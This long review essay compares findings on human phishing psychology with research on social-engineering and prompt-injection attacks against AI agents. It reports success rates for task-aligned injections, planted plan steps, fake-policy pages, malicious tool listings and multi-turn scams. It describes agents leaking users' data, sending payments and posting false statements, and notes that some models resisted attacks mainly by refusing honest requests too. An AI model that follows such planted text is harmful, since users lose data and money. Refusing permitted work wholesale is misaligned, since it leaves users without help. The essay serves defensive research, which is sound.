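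Commitment means that people try to act consistently with what they have already agreed to. In another experiment from 1966, Freedman and Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their gardens. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign on the same subject. An attacker can likewise start with a harmless request and then present the harmful one as its continuation.

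*Understanding Scam Victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) draws seven principles from confidence tricks that a British television programme staged on members of the public. One is obedience to authority, which the paper calls social compliance. Another is time pressure, which pushes victims to decide faster and reason less. A third is distraction, in which the victim concentrates on something they want while the trickster does something else. Work is an effective distraction because, as Dhamija and colleagues point out, security is usually a secondary goal for someone trying to get a job done.

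Staged tricks show how a principle can work, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much each principle adds. Workplace data help somewhat. Steves and colleagues cite a study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson, which found that signs of authority made employees of an international organisation more likely to click. In NIST's own exercises, the two most successful messages were a notice from the director and a threat of disciplinary action. Both also fitted the organisation closely, and the raters counted the director's authority and the threat as part of that fit. The high click rates therefore don't show whether people responded to relevance or to pressure.

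### When an implausible story pays

Scammers sometimes benefit from an implausible story. In a 2012 paper, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked why fraudsters who promise a share of a fortune so often claim to be from Nigeria, when that story is notorious. He argues that sending the first email takes little effort, but the fraudster then loses time corresponding with people who reply and later back out. An absurd story discourages those people from replying.

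A simplified version of the argument needs three quantities. Let p be the chance that someone who replies will eventually pay, G the gain from a person who pays, and C the cost of corresponding with one who does not. Pursuing replies is worthwhile only if

p × G > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster gains $2,000 (G) from each person who pays and spends $50 (C) on each person who replies but doesn't pay. A convincing email brings 1,000 replies, of which ten lead to payment. The fraudster gains $20,000 but spends $49,500 on the other 990 people, losing $29,500 overall. An absurd email brings only 60 replies, but eight of those people pay, so the fraudster gains $16,000, spends $2,600 on the rest, and makes a profit of $13,400.

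Herley's paper presents a theoretical model and does not show that real fraudsters reason this way. The model also applies only where following up with potential victims takes a lot of work. A phisher who needs only one click, or one payment on a false invoice, has little follow-up work to save and every reason to be convincing.

### Spotting attacks and being willing to act

A person who clicks on a phishing email may have noticed nothing wrong, or may have had doubts and clicked anyway. Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell attacks from honest messages and the willingness to act as separate.

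The theory assumes that every message produces some degree of suspicion. Attacks produce more on average, but the two groups overlap, so each reader needs a threshold above which they reject a message. Let H be the share of attacks that the reader rejects and F the share of honest messages that the reader wrongly rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The first number, d′, measures ability, and zero means that the reader cannot tell the groups apart. The second, c, measures where the reader has put the threshold. A positive c means that the reader leans towards treating messages as honest.

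In Dhamija and colleagues' study, participants rejected about 53% of the fake sites and 25% of the genuine ones, averaged over all the sites. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.76, which indicates a modest ability to tell the sites apart, and a c of 0.30, which indicates some tendency to trust. If participants had become more suspicious but no better at telling the sites apart, they would have had to reject about 70% of the genuine sites to catch 90% of the fakes. The calculation treats 22 different people as one, so it is only an illustration, but it shows that when ability is low, catching most fakes through caution means rejecting many genuine sites.

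Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) applied signal detection theory to phishing in two online experiments. Participants either judged whether emails were phishing or decided what to do with them. They acted cautiously, but their limited ability to detect attacks still left them vulnerable. Those who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat an email as legitimate. Performance differed between the two tasks, so a test of whether people can recognise phishing is an imperfect guide to how they will act.

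Most workplace phishing exercises record only how people respond to fake messages, so a fall in the click rate could mean that staff have become better at recognising attacks, or that they now ignore more of their email, including genuine messages.

### Does training help?

Large trials have found that ordinary anti-phishing training does very little. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain and colleagues, covered about 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Some of those who clicked on a simulated attack saw a page with optional training. In the group with training, 801 people clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the group without it. The researchers conclude that training delivered this way can backfire.

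Ho and colleagues ran an eight-month randomised trial of phishing training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email saw one of four kinds of training, or an error page if they were in the control group. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% by the end, so an attacker who kept sending emails would eventually have got most of them to click.

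The effect was small partly because few people took in the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish them may be more careful to begin with.

Rozema and Davis trained people before the test instead of after a mistake, and made the training compulsory. It made no significant difference. In the test, 10.5% of trained employees clicked, against 9.8% of untrained ones. However, the untrained group had only 462 people, because the firm needed nearly everyone to complete the course on time. Training also appeared to reduce clicks on the hardest messages by about nine percentage points relative to its effect on easy ones. Rozema and Davis report no significant interaction between training and difficulty, although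 their p-value of 0.014 would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither conclusion is secure, because the small untrained group was split across three levels of difficulty.

What phishing training teaches may affect how well it works. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing campaigns, describes a 2017 trial by Jensen and colleagues that compared teaching people rules for spotting phishing with mindfulness training, which taught them to pause and think about the context of a request. Ten days later, participants received a simulated attack asking for their university passwords. Fewer people fell for it after mindfulness training than after rule-based training or no training. This was a single trial, and the test came soon after the lesson.

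### What could carry over to AI agents

Premise alignment is the finding most likely to apply to agents, because it doesn't depend on human weakness. Most invoices that reach a finance department are real, so anyone processing them, human or not, has good reason to process the next one. The restructuring email that worked on ChatGPT similarly fitted the user's request, but it also claimed authorisation, and we can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

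The results on visible cues apply only partly to AI agents. Software can compare a web address letter by letter and examine the certificate every time, so an agent need not miss a double v in place of a w, but only if its developer gives it the address and certificate. An agent that sees only the text of an email is in the same position as the five participants who looked only at the page, because everything it could use to judge the sender came from the sender.

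Fluency and limited attention are more closely tied to human psychology. A model that receives a sentence as text gets the same input whatever its colour on a screen. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that models tend to choose well-written questions, but experiments on human readers cannot explain why.

It is less clear how authority, commitment and time pressure apply to models. A model has no career to protect, but it has learned from human writing, in which people usually obey officials and keep agreements, and developers then train it to be helpful. In Boots's experiment, an appeal to an earlier agreement more than doubled the number of unauthorised requests. This looks very much like the effect of the small road-safety sign, though the cause may be quite different. Researchers have begun to test persuasion principles on models directly.

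Herley's argument depends on the attacker's costs, whether the victim is a person or an AI agent. A planted task that an agent completes in one run requires no correspondence, so the attacker gains nothing from an implausible story. When a fraud does need a long exchange, an attacker could have an AI system write the replies, which would lower the cost of pursuing each target (C) and weaken the reason for filtering people out.

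Signal detection theory applies unchanged to AI agents because it describes decisions under uncertainty, whoever makes them. It also gives a reason for caution in interpreting tests of agents, since an agent that refuses more attacks after an update may have become better at recognising them or may be refusing more of everything. Testers can tell which only if they include honest requests.

The disappointing results of staff training are less relevant to agents, because developers can change a model's behaviour directly and a model cannot leave a lesson early. But employees react differently to the same email, so one may report an attack that another falls for. On 17 of Rozema and Davis's messages, at least one employee clicked and at least one reported the attack, and in about half of those cases the first report came before the first click. A group of identical agents may lack this protection,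 because copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake together.

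## How do attackers fit a harmful action to what the agent is doing?

Phishing messages work best when they match the recipient's job, and attackers can similarly match a planted task to an agent's work. They can present the harmful action as the next step in the agent's current task. They can also offer a tool or source with a description that makes the agent choose it over legitimate ones. This second method gives the agent no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions won't detect it.

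### Harm presented as help

A task-aligned injection is an indirect prompt injection worded as help with the agent's current task. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used this technique against agents that operate a web browser. They disguised the injected text as a suggestion, a system notice or a refinement of the user's request. For example, the text might say that the page was out of date and link to a fuller version elsewhere. An agent asked for a good summary has an obvious reason to follow that link.

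The researchers built a travel website about European cities and posted their attacks as visitors' comments. They gave four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, ordinary tasks such as summarising the page. The attacks made agents abandon the task, send a file from the user's computer to a stranger, and post a false confession of theft on a test Twitter account. In one case, an agent working in the user's own browser joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on, and said it did so to get a better summary.

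Shapira and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, using the Browser Use agent with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks that stalled the agent or sent it to another site succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, and those that took a file or posted on social media succeeded 80% to 100%. These rates are for the final wording of each attack, which the researchers sometimes revised to suit a particular model, and the models tested are now old.

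They report no matching trials in which the comments simply gave orders, so we can't tell from the rates how much the helpful wording added. The nearest evidence is an observation that Operator was less likely to warn of an attack or ask for confirmation when the text recommended an action than when it commanded one. Shapira and colleagues give no counts for this.

### A bridge from the task to the harm

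*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions related to the agent's task with unrelated ones. The attacker needs more access than someone posting a comment, because the attack changes the agent's stored plan. An attacker could reach the plan through a compromised browser extension, for instance, or through insecure storage on the user's device. The main target was Agent-E, in which one model (here GPT-4o) writes a list of steps and another carries them out in a browser. After each step, the planning model checks progress against the list.

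The researchers wrote 15 test cases for each of four aims and ran each case five times. When the added step was related to the user's task, the attack succeeded in 94.7% of opinion tasks and 18.7% of factual ones. When the step was unrelated, it succeeded in 70.7% of opinion tasks and no factual ones.

Opinion questions are easier to attack because they have no settled answer for the model to compare with the attacker's. A plan that names the wrong country as the most populous contradicts a fact GPT-4o can recall. No such fact determines the most influential technology product, and the agent even named Rebecca Black's song "Friday". An attack on an opinion task succeeded if the agent gave the attacker's answer, so the 94.7% measures how easily an attacker can bias a judgement, not how often an agent will do something dangerous.

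When attackers had the more harmful aim of sending the user's address and date of birth to an outside site, unrelated steps never worked, while related ones worked 35.6% of the time. The most successful version, at 53.3%, used a chain of steps in which each followed from the one before. The agent searched for a recipe, then for restaurants serving the dish, then used the user's address to find the closest one, and finally sent the address to the outside site.

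Patlan and colleagues explain this by measuring how close each injection was in meaning to the user's task and to the attacker's goal. An unrelated instruction is close to the goal but far from the task, so the planner tends to reject it. An instruction that is merely related to the task may fit it without leading convincingly to the harm. The chain stays fairly close to both the task and the goal. The measurements cover only the first nine of 45 tasks, so they illustrate the explanation more than they confirm it.

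The success rates on that larger set followed the same order. Chained steps worked in 46% of cases against Agent-E, compared with 20.6% for steps that were only related. Against Browser Use, which has no separate planner, the figures were 63% and 31%, and even unrelated steps worked 19% of the time. Checking each step against the user's request therefore seems to protect an agent mainly from steps that don't fit.

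### Changing a value instead of adding a step

An attacker may not need to add a step if the task already includes a suitable one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that corrupt a decision the agent has to make anyway. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over damaged goods and base the refund on the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains an argument for $1,074.99. The agent will issue a refund with the same tool either way, so the attacker only has to change the amount.

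The researchers wrote 90 such cases, set in a company office, a software project and an online marketplace. In each case, they kept the harmful result the same but varied the false reason for it. The table gives average success across five models, including DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

| What the attacker's text misrepresents | How this works in the refund case | Success |
|---|---|---|
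| The rules | Policy supposedly adds repair costs to the refund | 21.2% |
| The available options | The system supposedly cannot process a lower amount | 19.0% |
| The facts | The authorised refund is supposedly higher | 18.6% |
| The goal | The text simply asks for the higher refund | 15.0% |
| The consequences | A lower refund will supposedly lead to a payment dispute | 13.7% |
| The meaning of the data | The recorded price supposedly leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% |

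Direct requests succeeded less often than false rules, options or facts, but slightly more often than false consequences or false readings of the data. Disguise therefore didn't always help, and the differences were only a few percentage points. But disguise did make attacks harder to spot. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack, it identified the text as manipulation 69.2% of the time for direct requests, and least often for false facts and false readings of the data. A filter that removed suspicious text cut the success rate of direct requests from 15.0% to 2.4%, but cut that of false facts only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

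### Why a loosely specified task leaves more room

In all of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the user specified which action to take or which record to rely on. The agents could have resisted the attacks by following that instruction, but the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time overall. Many real requests are much less specific.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay invoice 204, for £310, to the account on file. If a message gives the amount as £340 or gives a different account, the agent can reread the user's request and see that the message contradicts it. If the user instead asks the agent to sort out the supplier invoices, the same message doesn't contradict the request. The agent has to decide which invoices to pay, how much to pay and when the job is finished, and it will base these decisions on what it reads. Even a demand to confirm the company's bank details could seem like part of the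 job.

This would explain why Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when users deferred to a document's instructions. The gap Patlan and colleagues found between opinions and facts probably has a similar cause, since an agent also has little basis for contradicting an attacker when a question has many acceptable answers.

A loose request can also lead an agent to act without asking for confirmation. Operator usually asked the user before submitting a comment on a website. Shapira and colleagues avoided this check by having the user ask for a summary, mention going out for coffee and tell the agent to handle everything "end-to-end". Operator then posted the attacker's embarrassing comment under the user's name, as if it were part of the summary. The user had broadened the task and made clear that nobody would be there to confirm anything.

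Vagueness alone does not always make an agent easier to attack. Sehwag and colleagues removed one necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date, from each request so that the agent would ask a clarifying question. Attacks consistently succeeded more often when they were placed in the reply to that question, but the incomplete request itself had different effects on different models. These requests were still quite specific, so the result may not extend to requests that leave most of the work open.

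*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, proposes that any authority a user delegates to a source is limited to the user's task and the policies that govern it. This principle easily rules out sending a home address to a stranger during a recipe search. It is harder to apply to "sort out the supplier invoices", because the user left the limits of that task unclear.

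### A website that helps before it asks

In most of these attacks, the attacker has to persuade the agent without having helped it before. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who helps first. The attacker runs a public website with a guide to an office task. The first five pages give correct help, and the agent can check each result itself, for example by running a connection test. On the sixth page, the attacker asks for something harmful and describes it as the next step.

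Xu and colleagues built 56 simulated workplaces by combining eight kinds of work with seven kinds of harm. The work included business transactions, IT operations and managing staff accounts. The harms were granting unauthorised access, leaking data, running untrusted code, altering critical records, weakening security controls, sending statements in the organisation's name and permanently deleting data. In every workplace, the agent could complete its task without taking the harmful action. They counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action took effect on the server, whatever the agent reported.

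In one case, a travel expense claim needs only the company's internal approval, and the money arrives the next day. The attacker's page recommends a faster route, in which the agent sends a travel company a letter in the finance department's name and the money arrives the same day. Sending such a letter is a normal function of the system, but the page describes it as a requirement. The page also cites a policy, warns that the payment will otherwise fail and sets a deadline of 16:00, none of which the agent can verify locally.

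In another case, the agent had already connected two systems and delivered all the data when it read a "mandatory" compatibility notice. It then loaded the attacker's package of rules into the company's order system, restarted the jobs and reported that everything was done, so the user would have received the finished work along with a compromised system.

The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 workplaces (85.7%) against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. It succeeded in 38 (67.9%) against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash, and in 34 (60.7%) against QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus. Its average success rate across the three agents was 71.4%, compared with between 19.6% and 32.1% for each of four older kinds of injection. None of the agents took the harmful action when there was no attack on the site.

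These rates are higher than a single attempt would give. The researchers tested each workplace up to twice and counted a success if either attempt worked. If every workplace had the same chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the reported rate would be

1 − (1 − p)².

A reported rate of 71.4% then corresponds to a single-attempt success rate, p, of about 47%. At the other extreme, if the attack always worked in some workplaces and never worked in the others, a single attempt would succeed 71.4% of the time. The average single-attempt rate is probably between 47% and 71.4%.

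The older attacks in that comparison also had no helpful pages before them, so Xu and colleagues reran two of them, EIA and EVA, with the same help. EIA adapts its instruction to the page, and EVA refines its wording by trial and error.

| Attack | Codex, no help first | Codex, five helpful pages | ZCode, no help first | ZCode, five helpful pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' attack | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
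| EIA | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| EVA | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

On Codex, the new attack was barely more successful than EIA unless the helpful pages came first. Those pages helped the older attacks fairly little, so the large effect came from combining the pages with a request that fitted the task. On ZCode, however, the pages raised the success of all three attacks by roughly 27 to 30 points.

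Xu and colleagues describe this as trust-like behaviour, but say they cannot show that agents trust a source as people do. The agent may instead be continuing a procedure. By the sixth page, it has carried out five steps, and the harmful request looks like the sixth. A useful control would put the last request on an unrelated website after the same five pages of help. If the attack's success rate stayed high, that would suggest the agent was continuing a procedure rather than relying on a particular source.

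The experiment also gave the attacker some advantages. The agents searched a private copy of the web that the researchers had filled with their own pages, and the attacker knew the workflow, the likely search terms and a suitable optional feature of the software. To test whether an agent would find such a site on the public web, Xu and colleagues published only the harmless help pages there. ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 cases and used it in 43. In the ten cases where it didn't find the page, similarly titled pages ranked higher. Attracting an agent to a helpful site therefore seems feasible, although the researchers did not test the harmful request in public.

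### Taking the shorter path away

Experiments on task preference don't show whether an attack depends on the shortcut it offers. Xu and colleagues tested this by taking an attack that worked and removing the shortcut, a passage that presented a quicker procedure alongside the normal one. They also removed four other cues, one at a time, and left the rest of the attack in place.

| Cue removed | Success on Codex | Success on ZCode | Average fall, in points |
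|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 67.9% | – |
| Policy wording | 12.5% | 41.0% | 50 |
| Warning of loss or failure | 18.0% | 43.0% | 46 |
| Urgency | 21.0% | 48.0% | 42 |
| Authority branding, such as logos | 29.0% | 43.0% | 41 |
| Shorter-looking path | 27.0% | 54.0% | 36 |

Apparent ease clearly mattered on Codex, where removing the shorter path cut the number of successful attacks from 48 to about 15. On ZCode the number fell from 38 to about 30. This suggests the same effect, but a difference of about eight in 56 could be chance if the two runs are treated as separate samples.

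Of the five cues, policy wording had the largest average effect and the shorter path had the smallest. A plausible reason is that a cited policy makes the action look permitted or even required, whereas a shortcut gives the agent a reason to take the action. Policy wording also had a larger effect than official-looking branding on both agents, though on ZCode the difference amounted to only about one workplace.

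The exact ranking of the cues is uncertain. On Codex, removing the branding weakened the attack less than removing the shortcut did, again by about one workplace. The cues also overlap, since a faster payment is more attractive when there is a deadline.

The five cues must have worked together on Codex, because the drops in success from removing each one add up to 321 points, far more than the attack's total of 86. The shortcut's 59-point drop therefore doesn't mean that it accounts for 59 of those 86 points. Removing any one cue lowered success to between 12.5% and 29.0%, close to the 25.0% that the full attack achieved without any helpful pages. ZCode's drops also add up to more than its total, but the attack remained much more effective there after each removal.

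A complete test would also add only the shortcut to a bare request. The experiment shows only that a shorter path can make a page more effective when the page already has a policy, a warning and a deadline. It is still unclear whether agents would accept a harmful action just because it was easy.

### Which harms, and which models

Xu and colleagues' breakdown by type of harm contradicts itself. They report that agents sent unauthorised statements in the organisation's name in all 24 cases, eight for each agent. But they later say that ZCode resisted nearly every attack of this type and that QwenCode resisted relatively often. They also call weakened security controls a particular weakness of ZCode because the attack succeeded in two cases out of eight, although attacks on ZCode succeeded in more than five cases out of eight on average across all harms. They may have counted failures as successes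 in this later discussion. Until they correct it, the breakdown doesn't reliably show which harmful actions agents are most likely to take.

Their comparison of two models from the same family is easier to interpret. The attack succeeded in 25.0% of workplaces with GLM-5.1 and 67.9% with the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's stronger focus on execution. It completed the helpful steps efficiently and then continued to the harmful one, whereas GLM-5.1 checked more on its own and more often rejected suspicious actions despite the pressure to finish.

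One pair of models cannot establish a trend. Developers also tend to use the name "Flash" for versions built for speed, so the result may reflect the kind of model more than its age. But the comparison shows that a newer model can be easier to fool, and the explanation is plausible because the attack exploits the habit of moving promptly to the next step.

### Winning the choice between tools

An attacker who supplies a tool can influence an agent before the agent has read any instructions from the attacker. Agents usually see each tool as a short listing with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, model the choice as if the agent gave every tool a hidden preference score and picked the highest:

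chosen tool = the tool t that maximises S(q, o, p, m(t)).

Here q is the user's request, o is what the agent has observed so far, p is the developer's instructions and m(t) is the listing for tool t. The attacker usually controls only m(t), but can raise the score S by changing it. Researchers don't observe S directly, so they infer it from the share of requests for which the agent picks a tool, much as they infer a model's preferences between tasks from its choices.

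Mo and colleagues tested four models in ten kinds of work, including finance and healthcare. Each agent held an invented person's details, such as a name, address and phone number, and its developer had instructed it not to disclose them. The malicious tool took such details as inputs. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, agents called the malicious tool 81% (GPT-4o-mini) to 96% (Gemma 3 27B) of the time, and they usually handed over the details. Task completion stayed at 86% or above, so the user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

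Attacks succeeded less often when the attacker did not know what kind of work the agent did. The success rate was still 83% for Gemma 3 27B and 77% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 39% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 23% for GPT-4o-mini. For at least some models, then, success depends heavily on how well the tool listing fits the agent's work.

The attack does not require much skill. Mo and colleagues found that listings a language model wrote from a simple prompt succeeded 72% to 90% of the time when the attacker knew the field. Refining the listings automatically added 4 to 12 percentage points. Words such as "comprehensive" seemed to make the agents more likely to pick a listing. All four models tested are old by now, and three are fairly small.

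### Praise that contains no information

An agent may have a good reason to prefer a listing that promises more, because the tool might be better. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separated praise from information by showing models two listings that differed in only one respect and requiring them to call one of the two tools. Some listings described a tool as world-class or popular, said that unnamed experts vouched for it, or promised delighted users. None of this praise contained a number or described a capability.

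Adding all four kinds of praise to a tool's listing raised its chance of being chosen by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini, the two small models in the main study. Adding a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it by 28 points for nano and about 40 for mini, so facts influenced the models no more than empty praise did. Position mattered more than either. Both models chose the first of two identical listings about 72 points more often than the second.

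Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job, depending on how obvious the problem was. Neither model chose a tool that lacked the required region or language, however strongly the listing praised it. When the tool's limit was a number, praise raised the rate at which nano chose an inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and the rate for mini from 0% to 21%. The models made these errors most often when the numbers were harder to compare. For a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in half of the trials without praise and in 80% with it.

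This resembles the difference between Patlan and colleagues' factual and opinion tasks. A plain contradiction between the offer and the request protects the agent better than one the agent has to work out.

Wang's results are limited because the models saw only two tools and could not decline both, whereas real tool directories are much longer. The results are also provisional because independent raters had not finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims. However, the effect persisted in three kinds of work that Wang had set aside for a final test, at 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. In a less controlled experiment, five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all favoured sales language to some degree.

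Honest companies have the same incentive as attackers to write this way. Wang calculates that when agents respond so strongly to praise, every provider gains by adding it, whatever the others do, unless adding it is very expensive. If all of them add it, nobody keeps an advantage, but a provider that stops will lose business.

Praise made the models at most three points more likely to choose a tool that asked for unnecessary access to data. Mo and colleagues' agents, by contrast, readily gave away personal details. This may be because Wang stated in the request itself that the task needed no personal data, whereas Mo and colleagues put their restriction in the developer's instructions. A specific request may therefore protect an agent when it chooses tools as well as when it chooses steps. But neither study varied where the restriction appeared, and the difference could instead be because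 Wang tested newer models.

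## How often do current agents act on plausible requests, and which cues move them?

In recent tests, agents acted on between 0% and more than 90% of the plausible malicious requests they received, depending on the model, the attack and what the testers counted as acting. Appeals to work already under way, or to something the agent has already agreed to, raise these rates most consistently. Urgency and claims of authority have mixed effects, and in emails they may help agents recognise an attack.

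### Old phishing emails and adapted ones

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents as inbox assistants. The agent saw one email at a time and chose an action, such as reporting it, archiving it, replying or clicking a link. It could also draft a reply. The researchers counted a phishing email as detected if the agent reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from it, and counted the agent as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply.

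Six agents first received phishing emails from public collections, mostly compiled in the 2000s. The agents detected all of the emails and complied with none. The researchers then adapted the emails to each agent, using an automated process that revised the general instructions for writing them and kept the revisions that made the agent fail more often. They excluded fake system messages and open commands to ignore earlier instructions, and had another model judge whether the emails were realistic.

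| Agent | Adapted emails detected | Adapted emails complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 emails, so a single email changes it by eight or nine points. The gap between Qwen and Claude is still far too large to be chance, and there was no sign of it in the results on the old email collections. Those collections have been public for years, so the models may have learned from them in training.

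An agent can miss an attack without carrying it out, because a harmless reply counts as a miss but not as compliance. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the attack emails adapted to it but complied with only one.

Tan and colleagues also wrote one set of emails for general use and sent it to nine other agents that they had not used in the adaptation. Four of them (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max) detected fewer than 10% of the attacks and complied with more than 45%. Qwen-Max complied with ten of the 11. The other five each detected at least ten attacks, and together they complied with one. These five included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

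The stronger agents' detection scores overstate how well they told attacks from honest emails. Each of them also reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from at least seven of the nine honest emails in the same batch. Archiving a genuine message is often right, but an agent that archived everything would get a perfect detection score. Explicit reports are a better sign of suspicion, and the agents differed more on these: GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 reported five of the nine honest emails, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reported one. Haiku also drafted an unsafe reply to a phishing email that it had put in one of the safe categories, so an agent can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it in the same response.

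### Familiar work and familiar warning signs

To find out which emails worked, the researchers had a model label 180 of the adapted emails for Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. Agents had missed 51 of these emails and complied with 21. The researchers calculated phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no features that ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

Commitment, the label for emails that presented the request as part of an existing task, had the highest correlation with missed attacks (0.24) and with compliance (0.14). Kimi K2.5 complied with one such email, in which a supposed engineer thanked the user for an update on a data migration, mentioned an earlier meeting and asked for the access token required for the next step. The restructuring email that worked on ChatGPT had a similar structure. A friendly tone also correlated with missed attacks (0.19) but not with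 compliance. Appeals to authority and urgency correlated with fewer missed attacks (−0.15 and −0.20, respectively).

These correlations are weak, and with 180 emails, the one between commitment and compliance falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The emails also differed between agents. If the adaptation happened to produce ongoing-work emails for the weaker agents and urgent ones for the stronger agents, the same pattern would appear even if neither cue had an effect.

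A small follow-up experiment avoids that problem by changing the framing while keeping the agent the same. GPT-5.4 missed nine of 12 emails with the original general-use framing, five when the researchers removed the appeal to ongoing work, and none when they replaced that appeal with authority and urgency. Gemini 3.5 Flash missed four, one and none in the same three conditions. Both agents changed in the same direction, but two agents and a dozen emails per condition are not much evidence.

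This conflicts with the common view, found in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, that models regularly fall for a false sense of urgency. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that urgency works, since their attack became much weaker when they removed its deadline or its official branding. The setting may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues put the deadline on a help page that had already given the agent five correct steps, while Tan and colleagues put it in an unsolicited email asking for a secret. Security advice warns about exactly that kind of email, and models are trained on a great deal of such advice.

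### Scams that unfold over a conversation

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against a scammer who could keep talking to them, rather than send a single email. Its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, were set in simulated apps for payments, shopping, travel, work and other parts of daily life. GPT-5.4 played the scammer, who could send messages but could not tamper with the agent's tools. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information. Most of the models tested also received 40 honest requests in each language, from genuine contacts who confirmed the request if the agent asked.

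| Model | Attacks succeeded, Chinese | Attacks succeeded, English | Honest requests completed, Chinese | Honest requests completed, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
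| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | 90.0% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 70.0% |

A low attack success rate can mean that an agent acts on few requests of any kind. GPT-5.4 seems one of the safest models in Chinese, but it also completed only 27.5% of the honest requests, so much of its safety came from inaction. In English it acted on 43.1% of attacks and 47.5% of honest requests, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar attack rate in English but completed 82.5% of the honest requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because a scammer could try up to eight requests and needed only one to succeed.

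In a typical scam, someone posing as the user's mother says that his father is in hospital. She asks for $50 for parking and food, then for money for a prescription, then for larger sums. This kind of escalation is a recurring cause of failure, according to He and colleagues, because the agent judges each payment separately and loses track of the total. Scams also seem to work better when the story fits the user's life. When language models designed the scams, at most 31.3% worked on Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% of those designed by people. The machine-designed scams tended to demand large sums at once and to mention details that were not in the user's records. Because they differed from the human ones in several ways, the gap can't be attributed to any single difference.

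Several models did much better in one language than in the other. The researchers conclude that resistance to social engineering depends on language. But they designed the two sets of tasks separately, with different characters and customs, so some of the difference may come from the scams themselves. Workplace scams, for example, succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

### Checking, and claiming to have acted

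The agents could have exposed many of these scams by phoning the relative, searching for the hospital or looking at the user's records. He et al. measured the share of claims that agents checked when they had the opportunity. No model reached 32% in either language, and the average in Chinese was about 14.5%, even though the standard prompt told every agent to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel. GPT-6 had the lowest attack rate but checked only 13.8% of the claims it could have, so it avoided scams mostly by being cautious rather than by checking.

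Checking more did not guarantee safety either. DeepSeek V4 had the highest rate of checking, at 31.6%, but three-quarters of the attacks in Chinese still succeeded against it. In one English conversation, it contacted all five people or services it could ask, but the scammer's accomplices answered every time, and it sent $6,550 in six payments.

Attacks succeeded much more often in the harder half of the tasks, where the agent either could not reach anyone to check with or reached an accomplice. He et al. conclude that being able to verify is the main defence. That is plausible, but the scammer also knew much more about the user in those tasks, including medical and payment records. Because both things changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

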